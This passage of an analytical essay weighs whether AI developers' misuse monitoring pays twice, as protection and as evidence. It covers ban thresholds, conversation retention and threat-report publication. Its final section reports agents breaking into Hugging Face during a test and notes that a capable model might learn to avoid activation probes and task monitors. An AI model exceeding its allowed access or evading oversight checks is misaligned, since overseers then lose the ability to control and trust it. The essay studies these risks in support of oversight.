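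Anthropic also lowered the amount of evidence it needs before acting. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the old policy let the company restrict users if it "learned" of a violation, whereas the new one requires only that it "suspect" one. The new policy also adds warnings to the list of responses and states that a blocked reply doesn't by itself indicate a violation. The lower threshold suits blocking, because a warning or a temporary limit can be reasonable even when the evidence is weak. But if Anthropic closes more accounts on suspicion, its ban totals will be even less useful as evidence of how many people misuse Claude.

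### Does monitoring pay twice?

The idea that monitoring pays twice, once as protection and once as evidence, depends on four claims:

1. Monitoring prevents harm that would otherwise have happened.
2. Its records reveal things that people wouldn't have learned in another way.
3. Someone uses this knowledge to prevent more harm or make better decisions.
4. Blocking and documenting don't interfere with each other so much that these benefits disappear.

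Monitoring almost certainly prevents some harm, because a classifier can block a dangerous answer and some users won't find another model that gives it. How much harm it prevents is unknown, for the reasons given above.

There is better evidence that the records reveal new information. Anthropic notes that a social media company usually sees an influence operation once its posts are circulating, while an AI developer may see it during planning. Without the conversations, outsiders would have had little chance of learning how the Yemeni cell diagnosed its failed rocket test.

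Developers use some of this knowledge themselves, as the new detections and rules show. Sharing it can also help, as when OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to an operation it might otherwise have missed. It's harder to tell whether threat reports help governments and the public make better decisions, and publication alone doesn't show that they do.

Even if either blocking or documenting did little, monitoring could still be worth running for the other. If every banned hacker returned the next day, the bans would be useless, but the records could still help victims find the intruders in their systems. The case for combining the two therefore depends mainly on how much each interferes with the other.

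### Where the two aims conflict

Blocking misuse early can limit what a developer is able to document. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account whose user was building a platform to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and political views. Anthropic linked the account to S2T, a commercial surveillance company. The work was at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets. The early ban may well have protected people, but Anthropic had to rely on outside evidence to describe what the later stages, the most harmful part of the scheme, might involve. That evidence came from a 2023 investigation by Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, who had found a leaked company brochure.

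Another operation had gone further, so Anthropic could describe it in much more detail. A Chinese-speaking user who knew no Arabic tried for several days to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur armed units. The user looked for targets with relatives in Xinjiang, which could give the Chinese authorities leverage over them. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The conversations are valuable evidence of how such recruitment works, but they exist only because the user had already reached real people.

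A developer can sometimes protect more people by watching an account for longer before banning it. Suppose an extortion group uses five accounts, each of which attacks one organisation every five days, and a developer discovers one of them. If the developer bans that account immediately, the other four may continue for another 30 days and attack 24 organisations. If it watches for five days and finds the rest, the group attacks five organisations before losing all its accounts. But the developer can't know in advance whether the account belongs to a lone criminal, in which case waiting allows one more attack and reveals no accomplices.

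Developers can often block misuse and still document it. They can block harmful replies without closing the account, or close it and investigate the conversations they have already stored. MUDDYCOAST's request contained the useful details, so Google would have had them even if Gemini had refused to help. Blocking and documenting conflict most when the missing information would only come from later conversations, such as the name of an accomplice who hasn't yet appeared. If serious harm is likely in the meantime, the developer should block first, because another victim is much worse than a gap in a threat report.

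Publishing a case can help offenders as well as defenders. Google expects other criminals to copy one group's methods because of the publicity, the apparent success of its attacks and the open release of its malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. This is only indirect evidence about threat reports, which don't normally include working malware. A report that only outlines a scheme should help imitators much less.

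The people described in the report may learn more from it. If a developer publishes ten of a group's web domains, the group knows which ones to replace and can guess that the others are safe. The indicators may also become useless quickly, since the Russian espionage group's agents already rebuilt its software whenever a security product detected it. Developers can reduce the problem by giving partners more than they publish. For instance, Anthropic published a sample of the French agency's fake news sites and made the full list available separately.

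Investigators also want old conversations kept, but deleting them protects users' privacy. In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million conversations were misuse. A developer that stores all of them keeps 100,000 conversations for every one that breaks the rules. If it stores only what its classifier flags, it keeps about 106 for each case of misuse it catches. This protects the privacy of far more innocent users, but investigators lose the unflagged conversations, which may contain most of the evidence against someone who splits a project into ordinary requests.

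How long a developer keeps conversations also affects what it can document. The activist's campaign on stolen keys lasted a month, so with a 30-day limit the earliest requests would start to disappear just as it ended. Keeping records for a year would help investigators follow slower operations, but would leave much more data for someone to steal or a government to demand. Stolen keys make this tradeoff harder because the same logs contain both the thief's requests and the victim's.

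A reasonable compromise is to delete most conversations quickly and keep the relevant ones longer once there is a specific reason to investigate. Developers would still miss some slow, careful operations, but protecting other users' privacy may be worth that loss.

### If powerful AI arrives soon

Anthropic warns that the risks from its models will grow with their capabilities unless developers and other defenders act. One could therefore argue that monitoring deserves priority if much more powerful AI may be only a few years away. Developers can change a classifier much faster than governments can pass a law. Investigators need practice at recognising serious misuse, and they can get it more safely with current models than with stronger ones. Monitoring systems also already process real traffic, whereas many other defences would have to be built from scratch.

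Delays in publishing would also do more harm if powerful AI were close. A nine-month delay would use up more than a third of the remaining time if powerful AI were two years away, but less than 4% if it were twenty years away. Findings about current models can also go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's 2025 conclusion about hacking did. A developer that expects rapid progress should therefore prefer short, frequent reports to thorough ones that arrive late.

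The argument is weaker if open-weight models soon catch up. If they matched the best hosted models after a year, monitoring would provide about a year of protection against each dangerous new ability. That year would be valuable only if people used it to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software or improving disease surveillance. Documentation would help them decide what to prepare for, so in this case blocking and documenting misuse would depend on each other.

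Another objection is that the greatest danger from powerful AI may come from models that act on their own, and cases of human misuse show little about that. People chose the targets in the major hacking cases, so those cases don't show what a model would choose. Many of the clues that investigators rely on, such as stolen payment cards and hidden locations, would be missing if a model acted on its own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, there was no customer to ban.

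This objection is right about motives, but misuse is still evidence of what models can do. If Claude can break into a company's cloud systems for a criminal, a similar model with the same tools could probably do so without being asked. Many of the monitoring tools are also useful for both problems. A probe that detects hacking from a model's activations can work whether a person or the model initiated the attack, and summaries of long tasks could reveal that an agent has strayed from its instructions. A capable model might learn to avoid these checks, as people do.

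Short timelines are therefore a better reason to invest in monitoring tools than to investigate more cases of every kind. They are also a reason to use those tools on a developer's own agents, including during tests, as well as on its customers. Investigating romance scams would teach a developer very little about a model that acts on its own, though it would still help the scammers' current victims.
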